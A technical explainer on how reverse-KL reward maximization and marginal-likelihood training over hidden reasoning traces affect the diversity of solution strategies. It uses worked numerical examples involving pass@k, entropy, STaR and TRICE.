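# Mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives in chain-of-thought training, and the diversity of reasoning paths

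## What do mode-seeking and mass-covering mean for reasoning traces?

"Mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe two ways a probability distribution can differ from the target it is trained to match. A mode is a peak in the target, a region of high probability. A mode-seeking fit concentrates on one or a few peaks and leaves the others nearly empty. A mass-covering fit puts some probability everywhere the target does, even if it also puts some where the target has almost none. For a model that reasons in writing, this difference can affect how many ways of solving a problem it still uses after training.

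A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. Many current models write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before the final answer. The probability of a whole trace and its answer is the product of the token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over everything it could write in response to a problem. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. The base model is the model before the training stage under discussion.

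One of the two relevant kinds of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open models from the research institute Ai2. RLVR uses a verifier, which returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The model works through the additions and puts its answer in a box, and a line of code checks whether the boxed number is 77, so any reasoning that ends in 77 earns the same reward. For programming tasks, unit tests serve as the verifier. Training repeatedly samples several answers to each problem and adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more probable. The standard objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, weighted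 by β, the KL coefficient.

The other kind is maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of examples. Pretraining works this way, and so does supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. When the examples contain only questions and answers, the training objective can still be the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the right answer summed over every trace that might lead to it.

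### Three ways to solve one problem

Suppose a problem has three correct strategies, where a strategy is a group of traces that solve it in essentially the same way. A is a direct calculation, B is a recursion and C is a symmetry argument. The base model solves the problem using A with probability 0.30, B with probability 0.08 and C with probability 0.02, and it fails with probability 0.60. Its pass rate, the chance that one sample is correct, is 0.40.

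Discarding the failures and dividing each remaining number by 0.40 gives the filtered distribution: 0.75 for A, 0.20 for B, and 0.05 for C. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, treat this as the ideal target for training with a verifier. Among all distributions that always answer correctly, it is the closest to the base model. It is also rather conservative. A remains fifteen times as likely as C, as it was before filtering, and a policy that matched the target perfectly would still produce C, the symmetry argument, only once in twenty tries on average.

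### The two directions of the KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a policy π lies from a target q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

The sums run over all complete outputs y, each consisting of a trace and its answer. Neither quantity is negative, and each is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The two are generally unequal, which Malkin (2026) singles out as important in *Distribution approximation*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. Both formulas compare the same pair of probabilities, but the forward KL averages over what the target produces, while the reverse KL averages over what the policy produces.

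The weights matter a great deal when a strategy starts to disappear. If we treat each strategy as a single outcome, B, with its target share of 0.20, contributes 0.20 × log(0.20/π(B)) to the forward KL. With natural logarithms, that is 0.60 when the policy uses B one time in a hundred, 2.4 at one time in a million and 5.2 at one in a trillion. This term grows slowly but without limit, and at π(B) = 0 the forward KL is infinite. B's term in the reverse KL is π(B) × log(π(B)/0.20). It is −0.03 at one in a hundred, almost zero at one in a million, and zero at π(B) = 0, whatever share the target gives to B. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, sets out both limits in this discrete form.

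Dropping B still incurs a penalty under the reverse KL, because the probability taken from B has to go somewhere. If it goes to A, A exceeds its target share and the penalty appears in A's term, but it is finite and often small. The table scores several policies against the filtered distribution.

| Policy | A | B | C | wrong | forward KL | reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches the target | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
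| drops C, keeps A and B in proportion | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.05 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.29 |
| A almost always | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| right proportions, but 10% wrong | 0.675 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.11 | infinite |

The last row shows the opposite asymmetry. A policy that keeps every strategy but also produces some wrong answers has a small forward KL and an infinite reverse KL, because the target gives wrong answers zero probability. The reverse KL is therefore also called "zero-forcing" (where the target is zero, the policy must be zero), and the forward KL "zero-avoiding". Kruszewski and colleagues describe mass-covering as a trade-off in which better coverage often comes with probability on poor outputs.

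Both directions of KL have the same best policy, as the first row shows, but they rank imperfect policies differently. *TMPO* uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the forward KL is below δ, no output's probability is off by more than √(δ/2), and it presents this as a diversity guarantee that reverse-KL training cannot offer. But an equally small reverse KL gives the same bound. The bound is also loose for rare strategies. At δ = 0.01, it allows an error of 0.07, which is more than C's whole share.

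Lambert shows in two lines of algebra that likelihood training minimizes the forward KL. The training loss is the average of −log π(y) over the data, which equals the entropy of the data distribution q plus KL(q‖π). The weights don't affect that entropy, so lowering the loss is the same as lowering the forward KL. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary language model must therefore give every training text some probability, and that in covering them all it also spreads probability over texts that appear nowhere in the data. Lambert also shows that reward maximization with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL, with a target built from the base model and the reward.

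### One Gaussian, two peaks

The usual illustration of these terms predates language models. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) fits a single bell curve to a target made of two, one tall and narrow and the other short and wide, under a range of divergences. At the mode-seeking end of the range, the best fit represents only the hump with the larger total mass, which need not be the taller one. The forward KL gives the bell curve with the same mean and variance as the target, which stretches across both humps.

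If the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3, the single Gaussian that minimises the forward KL has mean 0 and variance 10. It peaks midway between the target's two modes, where its density is about 28 times the target's. The forward KL strongly favours this wide Gaussian, which scores 0.46, over a narrow one that matches only the right-hand mode, which scores 8.3. The reverse KL favours the narrow Gaussian, which scores 0.69 against the wide one's 0.94.

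Minka also gives a discrete example, which is closer to text. Two binary variables are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4, so they always agree. The approximation has to treat them as independent. The forward-KL solution matches each variable's own probabilities, so it puts 3/8 of its probability on mismatched pairs, which never occur. The reverse-KL solution puts all its probability on (1, 1) and never produces (0, 0). If the two variables were the first and second halves of a proof, the forward fit would often join the opening of one proof to the ending of another, and the reverse fit would produce only one proof.

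In both cases the approximation is too simple to match the target, because a Gaussian has only one peak and independent variables cannot represent correlations. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) applies the same intuition to distillation (training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher"), and states that the student in its illustration has one peak and limited capacity. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also treat this limit on the approximation as central, and they argue that the intuition does not necessarily apply to a family as flexible as a language model.

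### Entropy and pass@k

Researchers mostly track diversity with two numbers. The first is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For the choice of the next token a after a given stretch of text s it is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is zero when one token is certain and log 2, about 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely. Policy entropy is the average of this quantity over the positions in sampled responses and over a set of problems. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the definition in this form, as does *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), which uses the term "entropy collapse" for a rapid drop in policy entropy during training.

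*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls entropy a direct proxy for the diversity of reasoning paths. This overstates the connection, because a policy that always uses strategy A but phrases it differently each time can have high token entropy. A policy can also lose strategies with almost no change in average token entropy. The choice among A, B and C in the filtered distribution has an entropy of 0.69, about that of a coin flip. In a trace of a thousand tokens, losing that choice altogether would lower the average per token by less than 0.001, too little to notice on a training curve. A fall in entropy is a reason to look for lost strategies, but confirming the loss requires sorting the solutions by strategy.

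The second number is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over problems. For one problem with pass rate p and independent samples, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The base model in the running example has a pass@1 of 0.40, a pass@4 of 0.87 and a pass@8 of 0.98. Rare successes raise pass@k substantially when k is large. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, shows one programming problem that the model solved with probability 0.005 per sample. By the formula, a hundred samples would solve it about 39% of the time. Over the paper's full set of 164 problems, the model solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k at large k, often called coverage, therefore measures what a model can solve given many attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues set k at 256.

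Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k needs an estimate. Chen and colleagues draw n samples for each problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct sample. With n = 10, c = 4 and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups, and 20 of them contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 1 − 20/120, or about 0.83.

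Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. Take p = 0.40 and n = k = 2, where the true pass@2 is 0.64. Two samples contain exactly one success with probability 0.48, and two successes with probability 0.16. The substitution gives 0.75 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an average of 0.52. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 1 in both cases, for an average of 0.64. The substitution's error shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that a gap remained even with n above five times k, so a model can look better simply because someone drew more samples from it.

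The same paper has early evidence that diversity and pass@k are connected. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the token probabilities. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of samples at higher temperatures, which helps because only one of the hundred has to be correct. But pass@k depends only on whether samples are correct, not on how they reach the answer, so a policy that always solved the example problem by strategy A would score 1 at every k.

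### The textbook prediction

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the reverse KL implicit in RLVR makes the trained models accurate but less diverse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise argues that the standard RLVR methods are prone to collapse because they all minimize a reverse KL. It adds that the forward KL would cover the modes but requires sampling from the target, which it calls intractable. That claim is too strong for a problem like the one above, where sampling the base model and discarding the failures yields one draw from the filtered distribution per 2.5 attempts on average, but it is fair for problems that the base model almost never solves.

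*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with a reverse KL led to a single style of solution and training with a forward KL led to several, which fits the prediction. However, that experiment used the KL as a penalty to keep the policy close to the base model, rather than to fit the policy to a target of correct answers.

For the problem with three strategies, the textbook contrast predicts that a model trained to maximize reward will always use A, while one trained to maximize likelihood will use all three in proportions close to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05.

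## What does reward maximization with a KL penalty aim at?

Algebra can settle whether a model trained to maximize reward should end up using only strategy A, because the best possible policy has a simple formula. For a single problem, let π₀ be the base model and r(y) the reward for an output y. The standard objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

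The first term of J is the policy's pass rate when the reward comes from a verifier, and the second is the KL penalty. Training maximizes the average of J over many problems. A policy flexible enough to treat each problem separately would do this by maximizing J on each one.

### From a penalty to a target

The penalty contains a KL divergence that compares the policy with the base model. The derivation below produces a second one, which compares the policy with the tilted distribution. The tilted distribution is the base model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

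$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the reverse KL and expanding the logarithm gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta) &= \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \log Z\right]\\ &= \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \log Z\\ &= \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,J_\beta(\pi),\end{aligned}$$

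and rearranging the last line gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)\right].$$

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. Training can therefore raise J only by lowering the reverse KL to the tilted distribution p_β. J reaches its maximum, β log Z, only when π = p_β. If the model cannot represent p_β, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL to p_β.

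The example with three strategies makes the identity concrete. At β = 1, log Z is 0.523, and each policy in the table falls short of that score by exactly its reverse KL to the tilted distribution. (The numbers assume that each policy varies its wording within a strategy as the base model does.)

| Policy | pass rate | KL from base model | J at β = 1 | reverse KL to tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
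| base model | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.123 |
| tilted distribution | 0.644 | 0.121 | 0.523 | 0 |
| filtered distribution | 1 | 0.916 | 0.084 | 0.439 |
| A only | 1 | 1.204 | −0.204 | 0.727 |

With so heavy a penalty, leaving the base model alone scores better than either policy that always answers correctly.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues published this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), noting that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimal policy in 2019 without deriving it. They argue that KL-penalized reward maximization is also a form of distribution matching, in which one first writes down a target distribution and then fits the model to it. They add that the reward and β completely determine the target here. A reward that scores one text at a time cannot specify that half of all texts should mention women, for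 example, just as a verifier cannot specify that a fifth of all solutions should use recursion. Any such proportions in the target have to come from the base model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. They treat the exponentiated reward as a probability, so the reward cannot be positive. A verifier's reward of 1 violates that condition, but subtracting 1 from every reward fixes this without changing p_β, because it scales exp(reward/β) and Z by the same factor.

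The evidence then behaves like a faulty checker that accepts every correct answer and accepts a wrong one with probability e^(−1/β). This is about one wrong answer in three at β = 1, and about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. If we sample from the base model and keep only what the checker accepts, we get exact samples from the tilted distribution. In this reading, reinforcement learning is variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimizing the reverse KL to it.

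### Correct answers keep their proportions

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what the target looks like when the reward is only ever 0 or 1. Write A₁ for the base model's pass rate and A₀ = 1 − A₁ for its failure rate (neither has anything to do with strategy A). The normalizing constant then has just two terms, Z = A₀ + A₁e^(1/β). Every correct output's probability rises by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z, and every wrong output's probability falls by the factor 1/Z. The target's pass rate is

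$$\mu(\beta) = \frac{A_1 e^{1/\beta}}{A_0 + A_1 e^{1/\beta}}.$$

In other words, the odds of a correct answer increase by a factor of e^(1/β). For the running example, the targets are:

| β | A | B | C | wrong | pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (base model) | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.129 | 0.032 | 0.356 | 0.644 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.166 | 0.042 | 0.169 | 0.831 |
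| 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.00007 | 0.9999 |

A is 3.75 times as likely as B in every row. GX-Chen and colleagues state the general rule that two outputs with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. A weaker penalty moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing the ratios between the correct ones.

So the textbook prediction fails for the ideal optimum. The target keeps every correct strategy the base model has and uses each one more often. The chance that twenty samples include the symmetry argument, C, rises from about 33% for the base model to 64% for the target at β = 0.1. The target also has a higher pass rate on every problem that the base model solves only some of the time, so a policy that reached the target would have a higher pass@k at every k.

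Entropy would still fall, from 0.95 for the base model to 0.69 for the filtered distribution, if we count failure as a single outcome among the four. Every strategy remains, and the drop comes entirely from removing wrong answers. It would be larger if we counted each way of being wrong separately.

GX-Chen and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula. They call a solution multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability, and many of these targets don't meet that standard. If the base model used A a million times as often as C, the optimal policy would too, and C would never appear in practice. This criticism of the target is fair, because reward maximization does nothing to promote a rare but correct strategy. But the imbalance was already in the base model, so it cannot explain why a trained model would use a smaller range of correct strategies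 than its base model.

GRPO, the common RLVR algorithm that scores each sample against others for the same problem, does not quite use the raw reward. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that this widens the gap between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current pass rate. If each round of training fully solves its own optimization problem, the pass rate follows the recursion

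$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{A_0}{A_1}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the running example at β = 1, the pass rate goes from 0.40 to 0.84, 0.91 and 0.96 in three rounds, well past the 0.644 that the raw reward would give. The factor still depends only on whether an answer is correct, so A, B and C keep their proportions in every round. Mroueh's analysis allows any distribution as a policy and leaves out clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a single update can go.

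The pass-rate formula also shows that β is hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the base model's pass rate. Dymetman calculates that a target pass rate of 0.9 requires β = 0.23 if the base model solves the problem 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it solves it half the time. If the base model's pass rate is already 0.9, β has to be infinite. Dymetman suggests choosing the target pass rate directly and computing β from it.

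The same difficulty arises among the problems in one training set, which normally share a single β. At β = 0.1, a problem with a base pass rate of 0.40 has a target pass rate of 0.9999, while one that the base model solves once in a million attempts has a target of only 0.02. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds of a correct answer increase by a factor of about 10^434, so the target is almost fully correct even for problems that the base model would never solve in practice. The formula gives the optimum but does not show whether training would ever sample a correct answer to learn from.

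### The limit of a vanishing penalty

As β shrinks towards zero, wrong answers disappear from the tilted distribution and it approaches the filtered distribution, as Kruszewski and colleagues proved. A short proof shows why this is the fully correct policy closest to the base model. Call the filtered distribution p\*. On correct outputs, π₀(y) = A₁p\*(y), so for any fully correct policy π,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_*) + \log\frac{1}{A_1}.$$

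The last term is the same for every such policy, and the remaining divergence is zero only at p\*. In the running example, a perfectly accurate policy has a KL divergence from the base model of at least log(1/0.40) = 0.92. The divergence is 0.97 if the policy drops C and keeps A and B in proportion, 1.20 if it uses only A, and 3.91 if it uses only C. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves the same fact about rejection sampling, which samples from the base model and discards the failures.

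Dymetman adds that the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one in forward KL. KL(p\*‖p_β) equals −log μ(β), which is 0.44 at β = 1 and 0.00007 at β = 0.1. The reverse, KL(p_β‖p\*), is infinite for every β above zero because the tilted distribution still produces some wrong answers.

An ordinary language model's final layer assigns a nonzero probability to every token, so wrong answers always keep some probability. The reverse KL from the policy to the filtered distribution is therefore infinite, whether the policy is right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. Training can't minimize this reverse KL directly and needs the tilted distribution as its target instead, although the forward KL to the filtered distribution remains finite and usable.

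The limit also protects diversity less than it appears to, because the incentive to keep every strategy shrinks along with β. Given the costs above, the filtered distribution scores 0.29 × β higher than the policy that uses only A. At β = 0.001, the difference is 0.0003, which a pass-rate gain of 0.03 percentage points would cancel. When β is below about 0.15, the policy that uses only A also scores higher than one that keeps all three strategies in proportion but is wrong 10% of the time.

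Dymetman gives a similar example with three correct outputs and two wrong ones. One candidate policy is 93% correct and close to the filtered distribution. Another is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is small enough, the more concentrated policy scores higher than the other, though the filtered distribution outscores both. But a training run that stops short of the optimum can raise its score much more by improving accuracy than by keeping the right proportions.

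### No penalty at all

Many RLVR systems now set β to zero. The usual reason, given in *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system, is that a model learning to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting point anyway, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. But the ideal optimum doesn't require a large move, since perfect accuracy needs a divergence of only log(1/A₁) on each problem. That is 0.92 in the running example and 6.9 for a problem the base model solves once in a thousand attempts.

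Without the penalty, J is the pass rate, and every policy that always answers correctly scores 1. That includes the filtered distribution, a policy that always uses A, one that always uses C, one that recites a single memorized trace, and any mixture of these. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of the objective, since there are infinitely many optima. *DAPO* uses −1 instead of 0 as the reward for a wrong answer, but these policies still tie.

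The limit as β approaches zero selects a single distribution, even though all fully correct policies tie at β = 0, because the limit is taken after finding the best policy for each positive β. At any β above zero, the filtered distribution scores higher than every other fully correct policy by β times the difference in their divergence from the base model. This lead shrinks steadily as β decreases but stays positive until β reaches zero.

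Maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes a language model collapse when one output has a higher reward than all the others, because the best policy then produces only that output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that collapse is unavoidable, but a verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, so the objective allows collapse but doesn't favor it. Kruszewski and colleagues make the more careful claim that without the penalty (β = 0), "no safeguard remains to preserve diversity".

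The path training takes determines which of the tied policies a model reaches, and idealized analyses disagree about the result. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training without a penalty ends at the fully correct policy closest to the base model, which in the example keeps A, B and C at 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, conclude that training without a penalty keeps only the valid strategies with the largest initial probability, which would leave only A. In their model, even a tiny penalty preserves the base model's proportions among the valid strategies for a training problem, if training runs to convergence.

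Real training runs may not behave this way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 to GRPO left pass@1 about the same but sharply lowered pass@128. At the optimum, such a penalty would protect the rarer solutions, so this result suggests the trained model was some distance from that optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley distinguish two ways training can go wrong: the target may be bad, or the model may fail to approximate it. With binary rewards and any positive β, the target keeps all correct strategies in their original proportions to one another, so a model that has collapsed has not reached it. With β = 0, a collapsed policy is one of many optima, and the objective alone does not determine which one training reaches. Either way, collapse needs a further cause, such as a model that cannot represent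 the target, unequal rewards for correct answers, or the training dynamics.

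## What does maximum likelihood over hidden reasoning traces aim at?

Maximum-likelihood training is supposed to be mass-covering, but whether it preserves the recursion (B) and the symmetry argument (C) in the running example depends on what the training data contain. If every example includes a worked solution, minimizing the forward KL pushes the model to cover those solutions. But many reasoning datasets contain only questions and final answers, so the model has to generate the reasoning itself.

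The trace z is then a latent variable, meaning something the model generates but the data leave out. For a question x with answer y, training maximizes the logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \log \sum_z p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,z).$$

Here p_θ is the policy with weights θ. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a reasoning model with this sum, and *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) made its logarithm the training objective. Phan and colleagues mostly treat the answer as a fixed function of the trace, since a trace that ends with "The answer is (a)" already determines the answer. In that case p(y|x,z) is 1 for traces that end in y and 0 for all others. If y is the only correct answer, the sum is the pass rate. For the base model in the running example, the objective is log 0.40,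 or −0.92.

### The forward KL covers answers

Let q(y|x) be the distribution of answers in the data. As with any likelihood training, maximizing the average of log p_θ(y|x) minimizes KL(q‖p_θ). But this is a divergence between two distributions over answers. If the data also included traces, the forward KL would have a second term (leaving out x for brevity):

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,y)\,\|\,p_\theta(z,y)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y)\,\|\,p_\theta(y)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid y)\big)\Big].$$

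The first term compares answers, and the second compares the traces behind each answer. The marginal likelihood contains only the first. The table gives both versions for the running example, with the filtered distribution as the target for traces. (As before, each strategy counts as one outcome.)

| Policy | A | B | C | wrong | forward KL, answers only | forward KL, traces and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
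| base model | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| filtered distribution | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| A almost always | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

When a problem has a single accepted answer, every policy that always gives that answer has a likelihood of 1. The same policies maximize expected reward without a KL penalty, because the logarithm of the pass rate peaks where the pass rate does. So for any one problem, the "mass-covering" objective and the unpenalized "mode-seeking" one have the same optima. Phan and colleagues note that even a model that has memorized one correct trace for each training question is at a global optimum of the marginal likelihood on that training set.

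An objective that covers all the reference answers can still protect different strategies when the answers show which strategy was used. If the reference programs for a coding task include both loops and recursion, a model that never writes a recursive program has an infinite forward KL. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that doesn't protect strategies even in this case, because it maximizes the total probability of the correct answers, regardless of how that probability is divided among them.

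### The gradient averages over the posterior

Write c(z) = 1 if a trace ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Differentiating the objective gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \sum_z c(z)\,p_\theta(z\mid x) = \frac{\sum_z c(z)\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z\mid x)}{\sum_{z'} c(z')\,p_\theta(z'\mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x,y)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z\mid x)\big],$$

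where the first step uses ∇p = p∇log p. The weights c(z)p_θ(z|x)/Σc(z′)p_θ(z′|x) are Bayes' rule for the probability of a trace given the question and the correct answer, in other words the posterior over traces. For the base model, this posterior is the filtered distribution.

Each step is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but on traces sampled from the posterior instead of human-written solutions. In the running example, on average 75% of the traces in the first batch would use A, 20% B and 5% C. If the answer is not a fixed function of the trace, the gradient also includes the term ∇log p_θ(y|x,z), which trains the model to reach the correct answer from its own reasoning.

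Sampling from the posterior over traces is difficult in practice because the traces can't all be enumerated. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) replaces written reasoning with strings of reserved tokens, but it still treats the sum over traces as intractable and alternates between proposing traces and training on them.

### Frozen and moving posteriors

A more important question for diversity is whose posterior the traces come from. One option is to sample from the base model once, discard the wrong answers and fine-tune on the resulting fixed collection. This is the simplest form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues show that the gradient for its traces is

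$$-P_{\text{ref}}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big),$$

where p_ref is the model that generated the traces and P_ref is its pass rate on the problem. The factor P_ref gives easy problems more influence, but it does not change the optimum for a single problem, which is the posterior of p_ref. If p_ref is the base model, the optimum is the filtered distribution, and the relevant forward KL is the one in the table's last column. A policy that stops using C then pays for it. One in twenty of the fixed traces still uses C, on average, and each pass through the data raises C's probability again.

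Maximizing the marginal likelihood itself requires the current model's posterior instead, which changes whenever the model does. Suppose a trained model is always correct but uses A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Because the model is always correct, its posterior has the same probabilities, so the expected gradient is zero. Training has no tendency to return the policy to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, because the objective does not depend on those numbers.

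With exact arithmetic, this need not cause any loss, because a model that fitted the base model's posterior perfectly would reach the filtered distribution in one round and stay there. The loss comes from sampling error. Suppose each round draws eight correct traces from the current model and sets the new proportions to match them exactly. There is a 66% chance that the first eight don't include C, and if they don't, C can never return. Eventually only one strategy remains, which is A with probability 0.75, B with probability 0.20 and C with probability 0.05. After ten rounds, the chance that two correct traces use different strategies has fallen from 0.40 to an average of 0.10. If every round drew its eight traces from the base model instead, the proportions would fluctuate around the filtered distribution, and a strategy missing from one round could reappear in the next.

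A real language model would lose strategies more slowly than this, because its probabilities never reach exactly zero and training takes smaller steps. But *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a result consistent with this loss. Its RAFT++ method trains only on the current model's correct samples. Policy entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO, and accuracy improved more slowly once entropy was low. The paper suggests that GRPO keeps exploring because it also trains on wrong samples. Since both methods learn from the current model's samples, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the moving posterior.

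### Self-training on correct traces

STaR is the best-known early example of training a model on its own correct reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write a trace and an answer for each training question. They fine-tuned on the traces that reached the right answer, then repeated the process with the improved model.

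In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the hint and trained the model on the trace as if it had produced the reasoning unaided. After 16 rounds, the model added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, STaR scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

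Each round of STaR restarts fine-tuning from the original weights to avoid overfitting. But the traces come from the newest model, so the posterior still changes between rounds. STaR decodes greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, which yields one trace per question. In the running example, that trace would probably use A every time, so B and C would never enter the training data.

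Phan and colleagues found signs of this narrowing when they ran STaR on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. By the end, the training loss per trace was below 0.06 on every task and below 0.01 on 19 of them. A loss of 0.06 means the model reproduces a stored trace word for word with about 94% probability, so the next round of greedy decoding would almost certainly return the same traces.

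Randomly sampling several traces per question keeps more variety but makes the bias toward easy problems more visible, since a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 contributes nine times as many correct traces as one with a pass rate of 0.1. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of training models to judge code, tested this kind of self-training with fresh samples from the current model. The model scored 51.2 when trained on every correct response and 67.2 when trained on at most five per problem. The paper attributes the lower score to overfitting on easy examples.

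### Keeping a correct trace in memory

Rejection sampling is slow on hard problems. When the pass rate is 0.001, it needs a thousand attempts on average to find one correct trace. Phan and colleagues spread this work over the whole training run with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a distribution by making repeated random updates that leave the distribution unchanged.

The TRICE method stores one trace for each training question. Each time a question comes up, the current model generates a new trace, which replaces the stored one if it is correct. The model then trains on whatever correct trace is in memory. This rule is a valid MCMC update for the current posterior because the proposals come from the model itself and every correct trace has likelihood 1. On hard questions, however, the stored trace can be many updates old, so it reflects an earlier model's posterior and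 biases the gradient.

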